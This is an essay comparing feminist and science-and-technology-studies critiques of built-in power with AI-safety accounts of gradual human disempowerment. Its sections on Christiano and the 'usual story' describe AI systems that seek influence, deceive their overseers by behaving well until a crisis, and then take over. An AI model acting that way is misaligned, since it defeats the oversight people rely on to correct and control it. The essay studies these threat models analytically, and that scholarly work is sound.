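# Structural Critiques of Technology and Gradual Disempowerment Accounts of AI Risk

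## The two accounts and what a shared mechanism would mean

A structural critique of technology attributes harm to how people have arranged a system rather than to individuals' bad intentions. Feminist theorists and scholars of technology have written such critiques since the 1970s, arguing that machines, rules and organisations can put some people under the power of others even if nobody planned it. Gradual disempowerment is a much younger idea from AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It means that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of the idea.

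The two accounts look alike. In both, harm accumulates through steps that seemed reasonable to the people who took them, and it is hard to undo by the time anyone sees its full extent. If the accounts share a mechanism, nearly fifty years of case studies are relevant to forecasts about AI, and remedies that worked against older systems may work again. If the resemblance is only superficial, using one literature to support the other will mislead people about both.

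Suppose a welfare office buys software that scores applications for benefits, because its managers want shorter queues. The office is a sociotechnical system, meaning a set of people, machines, rules and organisations that work together and can only be understood together. When caseworkers stop judging applications and follow the score instead, they are delegating, which means giving a technical system a task or decision that people used to handle. Now suppose the software rejects a woman's application, nobody in the building can explain or overrule the score, and no other office pays benefits. Domination means being under the power of a person, group or system that one cannot hold to account or escape without unreasonable hardship, and she is subject to it even though nobody in the office wished her ill.

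### Structural critique

Brey (2007), in *The Technological Construction of Social Power*, traces the political critique of technology from Karl Marx through the Frankfurt School (German social theorists such as Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse) and critics such as Lewis Mumford and Michel Foucault. He writes that much contemporary work belongs to or draws on science and technology studies (STS), the academic field that studies how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. Brey names no women in this lineage. The feminist part of the tradition developed largely separately, from arguments about housework, reproduction, paid work and the exclusion of women from science.

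The American political theorist Langdon Winner published *Autonomous Technology* in 1977 and argued in his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" that the design of a thing can settle a political question. Donna Haraway, a historian of science who trained as a biologist, wrote "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) about the blurring line between people and machines and what feminists should make of it. The sociologist Judy Wajcman brought feminist questions into the sociology of technology with *Feminism Confronts Technology* (1991). Patricia Hill Collins, also a sociologist, wrote *Black Feminist Thought* (1990) about race, class and gender as interlocking systems of oppression. The book has little to do with machines, but later scholars of technology adopted its framework. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) did much to extend the tradition to machine learning.

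These writers disagree about a good deal, but they reject some of the same views. One is that a tool is neutral and only its users do good or harm. Another is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and fixes how society changes. Winner is the hardest of the five to place on determinism, because he took seriously the feeling that technology had slipped out of human control. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for one way this happens, in which people change their goals to suit the technical means available. In the welfare office, this would happen if officials began to define need as whatever the software can score.

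They also reject the assumption that domination requires a dominator who wants it. Brey distinguishes "power to", the ability to bring about what one wants, from "power over", the ability to control what others do or what happens to them. He argues that a power relation can exist without anyone intending it, since social structures as well as individual actions can establish one. He holds that the exercise of power is always intentional, though he concedes that this is "a mere matter of definition". On Brey's terms, then, the rejected applicant can be on the weaker side of a power relation that nobody is exercising. Calling her situation domination requires accepting that structures can dominate, which not everyone does.

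### From whimpers to gradual disempowerment

The AI safety account comes from the study of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted such catastrophes into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden disasters that end intelligent life. In "crunches", people survive but never develop much further. In "shrieks", they do develop, but only into a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In "whimpers", an advanced civilisation evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only in traces. Bostrom classed badly programmed superintelligence as a bang, giving the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculator and kills the person who asked.

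Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), also described a gradual form of AI risk. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the fact that machine learning is good at pursuing goals that can be measured. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out how to vote. Companies, police forces and legislators would use AI to pursue the measurable substitutes. Human reasoning would slowly lose its influence over where society was heading, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would get richer for a while. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The second half of the post described a sudden failure, or bang, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well while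 doing so serves them and then stop during some crisis.

The scenario in Christiano's post is less gradual than its reputation suggests. In the comments Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, objected that the wording led readers to think no robot army ever seizes control, and pointed to a *Vox* article that had read it that way. Christiano agreed that he expected a robot takeover soon after the gradual stage, perhaps within about a year. He had emphasized the gradual stage because people could still have done something then. Shulman doubted that this intermediate state could last. He argued that people who had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, and that people who had lost the power to repair it would go on to lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, a gradual loss of influence is a brief stage before a takeover or a recovery and hardly deserves its own theory.

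Andrew Critch developed the economic side over several years, in work that Kulveit and colleagues survey. In 2020 he and David Krueger, later one of the six authors of the 2025 paper, urged researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting. In 2023 he and Stuart Russell described companies that automate under competitive pressure and prefer to trade with other automated companies, forming "production webs" that have no reason to protect people. In 2024 he estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), leading to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the decade after. These are one person's estimates, and they describe a far more definite ending than a "whimper", with people dying from pollution, resource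 depletion or war.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) defines the slow path as an "accumulative" hypothesis and contrasts it with a "decisive" one, in which superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or cripples it for good. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller AI-caused disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. Her example is a 2040 scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the richest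 0.1% control over 70% of global wealth. None of these problems would be existential alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, markets crash and riots follow. Distrust that had been growing for years keeps governments from acting together, and regional conflicts widen into wars.

AI ethics researchers were already studying most of the harms Kasirzadeh combines, and she argues that treating "social" and "existential" risks as separate subjects leaves blind spots in which harm can build up. Her work comes closest to connecting the two literatures. Her method, though, is systems analysis, which follows a disturbance as it spreads from one subsystem to the next, and she pays more attention to feedback between subsystems than to which groups hold power over others. MISTER is also a thought experiment, and she leaves simulation and the measurement of thresholds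 to later work. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19. The pandemic shows how fast a local crisis can spread, but it is weaker evidence that such a crisis would be irreversible, as an existential catastrophe must be.

Other philosophers took up the idea. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment could interact to do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. He claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on Kasirzadeh's distinction to widen the range of causal mechanisms that AI safety debates consider.

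Kulveit and colleagues then argued that even without a triggering event, incremental progress in AI could bring an effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as machines, to mean how well a system satisfies what people want. Explicit alignment comes from people deliberately steering institutions, for instance by voting and buying things. Implicit alignment comes from institutions' need for human labour and thought. They argue that AI would weaken both by making people less necessary.

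In the usual story of a sudden takeover, an AI system with the wrong goals deceives its overseers, often after a jump in its abilities, and then gains a decisive advantage. In gradual disempowerment, no AI has to seek power, and each one may do exactly what its operators ask. Firms, governments and private individuals adopt AI because it is cheaper, faster or better company, and competitors displace those who hold back. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would therefore not be enough. "Gradual Disempowerment" states that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

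Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people lose their share of influence but stay well off, in an economy that booms while increasingly serving purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential. That judgement rests on the value of steering one's own future, and someone who cares mainly about living standards could reject it while accepting every causal claim in the paper.

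### Four tests and three possible answers

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, classes the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues together as gradual scenarios. But civilisation breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, while in Kulveit and colleagues' it may go on running very well with people no longer in charge. If two papers from neighbouring research communities can differ that much, a common mood is not enough to show that they resemble a feminist critique from the 1980s.

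A mechanism here is a recurring causal process in which certain conditions lead, through certain steps, to a certain result. Kasirzadeh compares her two hypotheses by the source of the disturbance, how it spreads, how the catastrophe develops and, later, what governance each one calls for. She counts them as different mechanisms even though both end in existential catastrophe, so a shared ending is not sufficient. Her comparison suggests four tests for whether two accounts describe the same mechanism.

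To share a mechanism, the two accounts must have the same starting conditions. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) begin with institutions that are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and say in a footnote that they will not argue over whether those institutions are just. Structural critics begin with societies in which some groups already dominate others. The difference may be one of degree, since Kulveit and colleagues also grant that present institutions reward some harmful outcomes, and that AI would pursue those outcomes more effectively.

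To share a mechanism, the two accounts must also have the same causal steps, in the same order and for the same reasons. Both involve delegation, but that proves little by itself, because every bureaucracy delegates. It is harder to establish what drives the delegation. Jedlička accuses both gradual accounts of AI risk of technological determinism, which structural critics oppose, and complains that the societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The second complaint has some force, because organised resistance plays a small part in both papers. The charge of determinism goes too far against Kulveit and colleagues, who attribute the adoption of AI to competition between firms and between states, which is a social cause. Jedlička also writes that feedback in these scenarios only reinforces the danger, but the 2025 paper does consider governments reining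 in the economy, and argues that this would leave people dependent on the state instead.

For the two accounts to share a mechanism, they must also describe the same result, with the same people losing the same thing. Structural critics mostly describe some people gaining power over others, while Kulveit and colleagues describe humanity as a whole losing its power to shape events, possibly with no human winner.

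The last test is whether the same interventions would stop both processes. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control of advanced AI development against decisive risks, and a network of bodies monitoring separate sectors against accumulative ones. This test is the most useful in practice. A targeted remedy that stops one process and leaves the other untouched is strong evidence of two mechanisms, but a blunt remedy that stops both shows very little. For example, a worldwide ban on advanced AI would prevent both a sudden takeover and a gradual one, and nobody thinks these are the same thing.

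All four tests depend on how finely one describes the process. Any two losses of power will match if described broadly enough and differ if described in enough detail. Bales faces the same problem when counting AI harms, since one could always count Monday's disinformation and Tuesday's as separate harms. His pragmatic solution is to divide things where doing so is natural and useful. For the two accounts, a useful level of detail is one that still shows where to intervene.

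The two accounts could be related in three ways. They may describe one mechanism, in which case they pass all four tests and differ only in vocabulary and scale. Evidence from a welfare office or a factory would then count directly for or against forecasts about AI. They may instead share some steps, such as the loss of anyone who can explain or reverse a decision, but differ in their starting conditions or results. Evidence would then carry over only for the shared steps, and a remedy might solve only part of each problem. Or the likeness may be superficial, coming from phrases such as "nobody intended it" and "little by little" that fit many social processes, including traffic jams and inflation. In that case, a well-documented example of domination by design would not be evidence about whether humanity is likely to lose control of its institutions.

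## How power over people is built into technical systems

Structural critics rarely set out their mechanism as a sequence of steps, which makes it hard to compare with other accounts. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, comes closest to doing so. By "politics" he means arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within them. He was arguing against technological determinists, and also against the many social scientists who had reacted to determinism by studying only the interests behind a machine and leaving the machine itself out of their explanations.

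Together, Winner's cases show a process with four steps. Someone picks a design that settles a dispute or favours one group over another. The design spreads because it is profitable or because officials approve it. Other people adapt by buying the same equipment, selling up, changing jobs or rearranging their days. Finally, the result looks like a plain fact about how the work gets done, and anyone who objects looks like an enemy of progress. The start matters most, because choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit until, as he puts it, "the original flexibility vanishes for all practical purposes".

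The first step in building power into a technical system can be deliberate. In the mid-1880s Cyrus McCormick II was fighting the ironworkers' union at his reaper factory in Chicago. He spent about $500,000 on moulding machines that unskilled men could run. The castings were worse and cost more, and he abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. Efficiency cannot explain that purchase. But because McCormick set out to break the union, the case is a weak test of a theory about harm that nobody intends.

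### The tomato harvester

A better test of Winner's argument is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California worked on from the late 1940s onwards. In one pass, it cuts the plants, shakes off the fruit and, in later models, sorts it electronically. Crews picking by hand had gone through the same field three or four times. The machine handled the fruit roughly, so researchers bred tomatoes that were tougher and less tasty. Costs fell by about five to seven dollars a ton.

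Each harvester cost more than $50,000, so it was profitable only for large growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while tomato production rose substantially. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry.

Nobody seems to have planned this. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who supplied Winner's figures, said the inventors had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner argues that the public agricultural colleges had for decades done research that suited large agribusiness, so they were likely to produce a machine for large farms. He compares this to a deck of cards stacked long before the game. When he wrote, lawyers for a group of farmworkers were suing the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university replied that accepting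 the charge "would require elimination of all research with any potential practical application". It was defending one machine as though it were practical research in general, and this kind of argument makes a choice look like a necessity.

Winner calls the job losses a direct consequence of mechanisation, but his figures don't establish this because he has no comparison with a region that did without the harvester. The federal Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican farmworkers to the United States on temporary contracts, ended in 1964, giving growers who feared a shortage of pickers another reason to buy machines. Growers could have raised wages instead, so the machine still mattered, but immigration policy was partly responsible for the job losses.

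Winner separates the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features, and he thinks adding electronic sorters to the harvester shifted wealth and power in California farming again. He also cites the historian David Noble, who compared two ways of automating machine tools. One recorded the movements of a skilled machinist and played them back. The other ran on instructions that programmers could write away from the shop floor. The two systems used similar components, but the choice between them affected how much control workers kept.

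### The bridges on Long Island

The example that made the essay famous is weaker. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's roads and parks, put about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, he made them low to keep out twelve-foot buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach Jones Beach, his showpiece park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. Winner's source was *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses.

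Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that Caro's evidence for Moses's motive consisted of two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, a Moses engineer, and one with a regional planner recalling events almost half a century later. Ordinary roads crossed Long Island, and a railway had run there since 1877. Most importantly, American parkways of the time already barred buses and lorries, with one apparent exception on the road to Mount Vernon, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to.

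Other historians agree. Kenneth Jackson of Columbia University wrote in a *Washington Post* fact check, excerpted in History News Network's *Fact Check*, that "Caro is wrong" and that the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design had attributed their height to cost. In City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far*, a former student of Jackson's cites a 1937 timetable of daily buses from Flushing, Queens, to Jones Beach. He adds that less than 5% of the city's residents were Black in 1930, so most people kept out by low bridges would have been white and working class. That counts against a purely racial reading, though Winner had also alleged class bias.

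Later measurements gave the story some support. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, quotes the findings of Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning who had doubted Caro's account. Campanella compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three other parkways of the same period. The Southern State bridges had an average clearance of 2.73 metres, against 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on the others, and he concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth. He also found that Moses had planned bus stops at another beach, Jacob Riis Park, so Moses did not object to bus passengers everywhere. Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, reports that historians still largely discount the story.

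The measurements show that the bridges were low for their time. Cost alone does not explain why they were lower than those on comparable roads, but the measurements do not establish a motive. The low bridges also made little difference while a ban kept buses off the road. Caro also wrote, in a passage reproduced in NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, that buses needed permits to enter state parks and that Black groups found these very hard to get. If he was right about that, officials excluded people mainly through the permit system.

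This fits the alternative that Joerges proposes, in which the power of a built thing lies in its authorisation, meaning the rules about who may legitimately use it, which people contest and change over time. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), a reply to critics, Joerges insisted that debunking the story had never been his main aim, and that Winner's claim was doubtful "for any technical artefact". That goes too far, because steps at an entrance stop a wheelchair user whatever the admission rules say. Winner discusses how American buses, buildings and pavements shut many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect, until a movement in the 1970s forced changes. New rules helped by making people rebuild these things. Raising twenty bridges also takes years and a great deal of money, while an official can change a permit policy in an afternoon.

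Even without the Robert Moses example, the claim still holds that designs can favour some people over others and that fixed equipment makes this favouritism expensive to undo. The argument may be stronger without him, since a structural account should not have to rely on a bigoted official with a plan.

### Technologies that seem to require authority

A smaller and cheaper tomato harvester was at least conceivable, but Winner also considers technologies that have no gentler design, so adopting them means adopting a form of rule. Friedrich Engels argued in 1872 that cotton mills, railways and ships would need strict authority even after a revolution, because someone has to coordinate the work no matter who owns the machinery. Winner distinguishes a strong version of this idea, in which a technology requires certain social arrangements to work at all, from a weaker one, in which it is only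 strongly compatible with them. Advocates of solar power made the weaker claim about small panels and local democracy.

Langdon Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular political arrangement is the atom bomb, which any government must keep under a rigid chain of command. He leaves the question open for factories and railways. The evidence tended to show that large systems suit centralised management, but there were counterexamples, such as Swedish car workers who assembled vehicles in teams and Yugoslav plants run by their workers. He was sure about nuclear power. If reactors came to run on recycled plutonium, which terrorists could steal, he expected governments to justify background checks, informers and wiretaps as safety measures. Once the plants are running and the plutonium exists, refusing such measures sounds reckless, even though the physics does not require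 them. Objections about liberty or fairness then lose to arguments about practical necessity.

Neff applies the argument to AI and concludes that the technology tends towards centralisation and control without accountability. One of her figures is that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. This supports the weaker version of the argument at most, because it describes who owns the data centres now, and a public utility or a group of smaller firms could in principle own them instead. Ownership figures don't show whether anyone could run the data centres without some central authority.

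### Gender and race

In most of Winner's cases, influence runs in one direction, from interests to machines to the people who have to live with them. Feminist scholars of technology describe a loop. Wajcman's *Feminist theories of technology* (2009) treats technology as both a source and a consequence of gender relations. People build equipment to suit their ideas about which work belongs to men and which to women, and the equipment then makes that division look natural. Cynthia Cockburn, who studied typesetters defending a male craft against computers, had already argued that gender and technology define each other. *Gender and Technology*, a chapter on the field's history, calls this work seminal.

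Wajcman wants to avoid both technological determinism and gender essentialism, the view that women and men have fixed natures. If the relation between gender and machines is fluid, neither shunning technology nor trusting it will free anyone, and she concludes in *From Women and Technology to Gendered Technoscience* that the key to equality is feminist politics. In *Reflections on gender and technology studies* she suggested that a fashion for studying consumption and cultural images had led scholars in her field to neglect design. This is a serious gap for the structural account. Unequal outcomes can also arise after a technology is designed, so showing that power enters during design requires some evidence from the places where people do the designing.

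Airport scanners show how power over people can be built into a device. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock describes going through security in Detroit in 2017 as a nonbinary trans person. Before the scan, an officer must press a button for "male" or "female", and the software compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that choice. For Costanza-Chock, the screen highlights the groin if the officer presses "female" and the chest if the officer presses "male". Either result leads to a search, which the protocol requires a male or a female officer to carry out. This is one traveller's testimony and does not include a false alarm rate. But the fault does not depend on anyone's hostility, because a body that fits neither template can raise an alarm under both.

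Costanza-Chock interprets the episode using what Patricia Hill Collins called the "matrix of domination", the interlocking systems of oppression that people experience all at once. Collins holds that people experience and resist oppression in their own biographies, in their community and its culture, and in institutions such as courts and employers. Because the systems interlock, examining them one at a time can miss the harm. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed this with a lawsuit that Black women brought against General Motors. The court considered sex and race separately, without considering Black women as a distinct group. It found no discrimination against women, because the company hired white women, and too little evidence of discrimination against Black people in general.

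Software audits can fail in the same way. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, found that computer vision systems performed best on images of white men and worst on images of Black women, and she had to build a new set of test photographs before she could measure the gap. *Black feminism and Artificial Intelligence* (Schelenz, 2025) defends this structural approach but notes that it has concentrated on race, gender and class at the expense of other systems of power, and that describing a group's experience can make the group look more uniform than it is.

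Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* adds an account of how the results of this process pass for neutral. Her phrase "the New Jim Code", which combines computer code with Jim Crow, the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South, refers to technologies that reproduce existing inequities but are promoted and perceived as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier era. Some of her cases are deliberate, but in what she calls default discrimination, designers repeat social divisions because they ignore them. The appearance of neutrality is part of the harm, because it is much harder for a rejected applicant to accuse a score of prejudice than a clerk.

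### The informatics of domination

Haraway's *Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) examines a whole economy rather than single devices. She used "informatics of domination" for the networks that were replacing what she called, with some irony, the "comfortable old hierarchical dominations" of industrial society. Haraway argues that communications engineers and biologists had both come to treat the world as information, and that once people can express something in a common code, they can take it apart, move it, recombine it and trade it. Managers then care more about how fast things flow through a system than about any particular worker or place.

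In working life this produced the "homework economy", a term Haraway took from Richard Gordon. Gordon meant that jobs in general, not only those done at home, were acquiring the features of jobs that only women had done, with little security and hours that had no clear end. Unionised white men were now vulnerable too. New communications technology let firms scatter their workers and still control them, but Haraway wrote that the technology had "made possible" the homework economy and had not caused it.

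Donna Haraway expected robots and automated offices to bring structural unemployment across the world, and she thought that public life was disappearing while the welfare state shrank. She warned of a divided society in which masses of people, especially people of colour, faced "general redundancy and impotence" and were controlled through entertainment and surveillance. In this part of her forecast, as in the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues, work, the state and culture fail people together, and nobody needs to seize control.

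In *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise* (The Yale Review, 2026), the essayist O'Gieblyn finds the homework economy in the AI industry. Contract workers in poorer countries label training data for two dollars an hour, and subcontractors employ people across the world who have little contact with one another, which makes it hard for them to organise. These cases illustrate the pattern but do not establish how much of the workforce it affects.

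Data labellers also show how Haraway's forecast differs from gradual disempowerment. AI developers pay them because they need the labels. Much of what Haraway describes is a world in which firms still need labour but can always replace any particular worker with another somewhere cheaper. In gradual disempowerment, machines replace the workers, and firms eventually need nobody. Haraway's word "redundancy" suggests something close to that outcome, but her workers are mostly exploited, which means they still have labour to withhold.

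Haraway also distinguishes winners from losers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat humanity as a whole, and she is more hopeful than they are. She pointed to a union of office workers as a model of organising, and to engineers in Silicon Valley who did not want to do military work. She argued that people could rebuild these systems because people had built them. O'Gieblyn objects that Haraway offered few concrete suggestions for doing so, and that even the companies that build today's AI models struggle to work out what happens inside them.

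### Where each account begins

Kulveit and colleagues start from institutions that serve people fairly well, but structural critics describe no period when this was true. Agricultural colleges worked for large growers before the harvester existed, and the belief that everyone is either male or female is much older than the airport scanner. The Black women who sued General Motors probably would not have seen the company as fairly aligned with them. Haraway warned that what people mourn in the old order was often a virulent form of oppression that nostalgia had made seem natural.

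This disagreement is smaller than it looks. The argument about AI assumes only that institutions respond to people more now than they will once AI has replaced most human work, not that they are fair. Someone can believe that companies and courts have always served white men better than Black women and still fear that everyone will lose what influence they have.

The two accounts differ on the cause, as the tomato harvester shows. A smaller, cheaper machine might have kept thousands of growers in business. Asking at the design stage whom the machine was for would have exposed the threat to growers and might have led to a better design. But the smaller machine would still have replaced the pickers, because that is what a harvester does. Gradual disempowerment extends the pickers' loss to nearly everyone, and a fairer design team would not prevent it.

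A structural critic can reasonably answer that the harvester ruined the pickers because they owned no land and had no say in the research. If the pickers had owned the farm, the same machine would have shortened their working days. On this view, how badly replacement hurts people depends on what they owned and controlled before the machine arrived.

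## Whether people have influence because institutions need them

The tomato pickers owned no land and had no say in the university's research, but growers could not bring in a crop without them until the harvester arrived. Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on this kind of need, which they say produces "implicit alignment".

### The argument premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that governments, markets and other large systems now mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues decline to argue over justice and grant that these systems do not satisfy everybody and sometimes fail. The argument requires only that these systems are somewhat aligned with what people want and that this alignment could be lost.

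Explicit alignment includes votes, purchases, strikes and boycotts. Implicit alignment works because institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers who are alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues consider the implicit kind more important and think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that both kinds of alignment weaken as institutions rely less on people. The implicit kind weakens by definition. The explicit kind weakens because much of its force comes from the implicit kind. A strike hurts only an employer who needs the strikers, and a boycott hurts only a company whose customers have money to withhold. An industry that people refuse to work in on moral grounds could use AI instead. Voting is a harder case for the argument because a ballot counts the same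 whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a government that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes and labour would lose less by ignoring them or taking away their rights.

The other premises explain why the damage would be severe. AI would be more effective at pursuing the harmful results that institutions already reward, and a failure in one institution would spread because institutions influence one another. If enough of them failed together, people could no longer command resources or affect events, and might not even be able to feed themselves. These premises are all claims about what is likely, so someone could accept the third premise and still expect the damage to stay small.

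### What AI would take away

In the economy, people's work produces goods and gives them the income to buy goods. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas provide it because they want wages, and the customer pays for it with wages from their own job. If AI does the work, workers stop receiving that money, and firms have less reason to make coffee for them. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, workers would be doing well while they still had the leverage to protect themselves.

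Labour's share of income stayed near 60% through the arrival of tractors, electricity and computers, which also counts against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do, and AI could do both. Labour's share is also a poor measure of influence. During the century in which it barely moved, American women won the vote, Black southerners gained secure access to it, and unions grew to about a third of the workforce and then shrank to about a tenth. Employers needed workers throughout, but how much say those workers had depended on other things.

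In relative disempowerment, labour's share of income falls towards zero and people live on investments, government payments or a universal basic income, while a growing share of GDP goes to AI systems' own operations, such as vast computing infrastructure. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, though entertainment and pleasant drugs stay cheap, and nobody maintains supply chains for them because they have so little to spend. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm.

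Property and taxation mostly determine whether people in these scenarios live comfortably or go hungry, and both depend on the state. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital does not preserve power through a period of rapid growth, because English landowners lost their power to industrialists. The landowners' disempowerment was relative, since many of them stayed rich for generations. But they kept their estates because courts and parliaments continued to respect their property rights.

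Governments need people for money, staff and obedience. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers who needed taxes and armies had to bargain with the people who supplied them, and Kulveit and colleagues use his work to explain why states became more responsive. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite for the same point, argues that governments built mass education after violent unrest in order to teach obedience. Rulers who need people therefore have reason to train them to comply as well as to listen to them.

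AI could supply what governments now get from citizens. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and AI systems could watch the population, administer the law and fight. They could draft laws so complex that nobody could use them without an AI adviser. The relative version of citizens' loss of influence might look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what to legislate and even what the law already is. In the absolute version, the state would treat its own population as a nuisance or a security risk.

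Revolt is the last resort in both versions, and Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why it might stop working. First, police and soldiers come from the population they control, so a government that goes too far risks their refusing orders or standing aside while others overthrow it. Autonomous weapons have no such ties to the population. Second, better surveillance could let a government detect and stop protests before they form. Both reasons assume that the government keeps control of its AI systems; otherwise, officials would be in the same position as everyone else.

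Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and practices that compete to spread. Until now, every idea has needed people to carry it. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems can write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material, so an idea could thrive because machines reproduce it easily. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting.

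The argument is weakest for culture. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating and journalists wrote about it, so human taste still largely determined what spread. To illustrate relative disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art and have stronger connections between tribes than ever, yet remain marginal within modern states. The comparison describes the result well but omits that these cultures became marginal because settlers and governments forcibly took their land and suppressed their customs.

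### How the three systems weaken one another

One reply is that each system can correct the others. Voters can tax automated companies, and public opinion can shame governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between systems carry harmful influence as easily as good influence. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. They also expect the same incentives to push all three systems towards AI at once, so that none would be in a condition to correct the others.

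The more original point in gradual disempowerment accounts is that protecting people's influence in one area can weaken it in another. Incomes paid out of taxes on AI profits would leave people dependent on a state that used to depend on them. Regulating AI-made media to protect public debate would give the government enormous power over what citizens see. Giving voters more direct control would make the state easier for them to steer, but also more exposed to AI's influence on their opinions.

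This shows that each remedy has drawbacks, but not that they outweigh the benefits. Tens of millions of people already live mainly on state pensions, and democratic governments still respond to them; politicians often fear older voters most. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among working people who pay the taxes and expect pensions of their own. If everyone lived on payments from the state, there would be no such taxpayers.

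### Indispensable people without a say

Structural critics can object that institutions have ignored many people they badly needed. On the eve of the American Civil War, cotton made up more than half the value of US exports, and enslaved people grew most of it. The nearly four million people enslaved in the United States had no vote, no wages and no right to leave. More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In 1919 the colonial government extended its wartime powers of detention without trial, and troops under British command killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar. A British law passed that year did put elected Indian ministers in charge of some provincial departments, so the bargain Tilly described was not entirely absent, but Indians got very little in return for their military service.

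Needing people can even lead institutions to dominate them more. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar suggested that where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, landowners have a strong motive to tie workers down by force, because free workers could demand high wages or leave to farm for themselves. The best-known test is Europe after the Black Death, which made labour scarce almost everywhere. Serfdom faded in England over the following century and a half, while lords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it. Landowners needed labourers in both places, so need alone cannot explain the difference. The historian Robert Brenner attributed it largely to how well peasants could organise against their lords.

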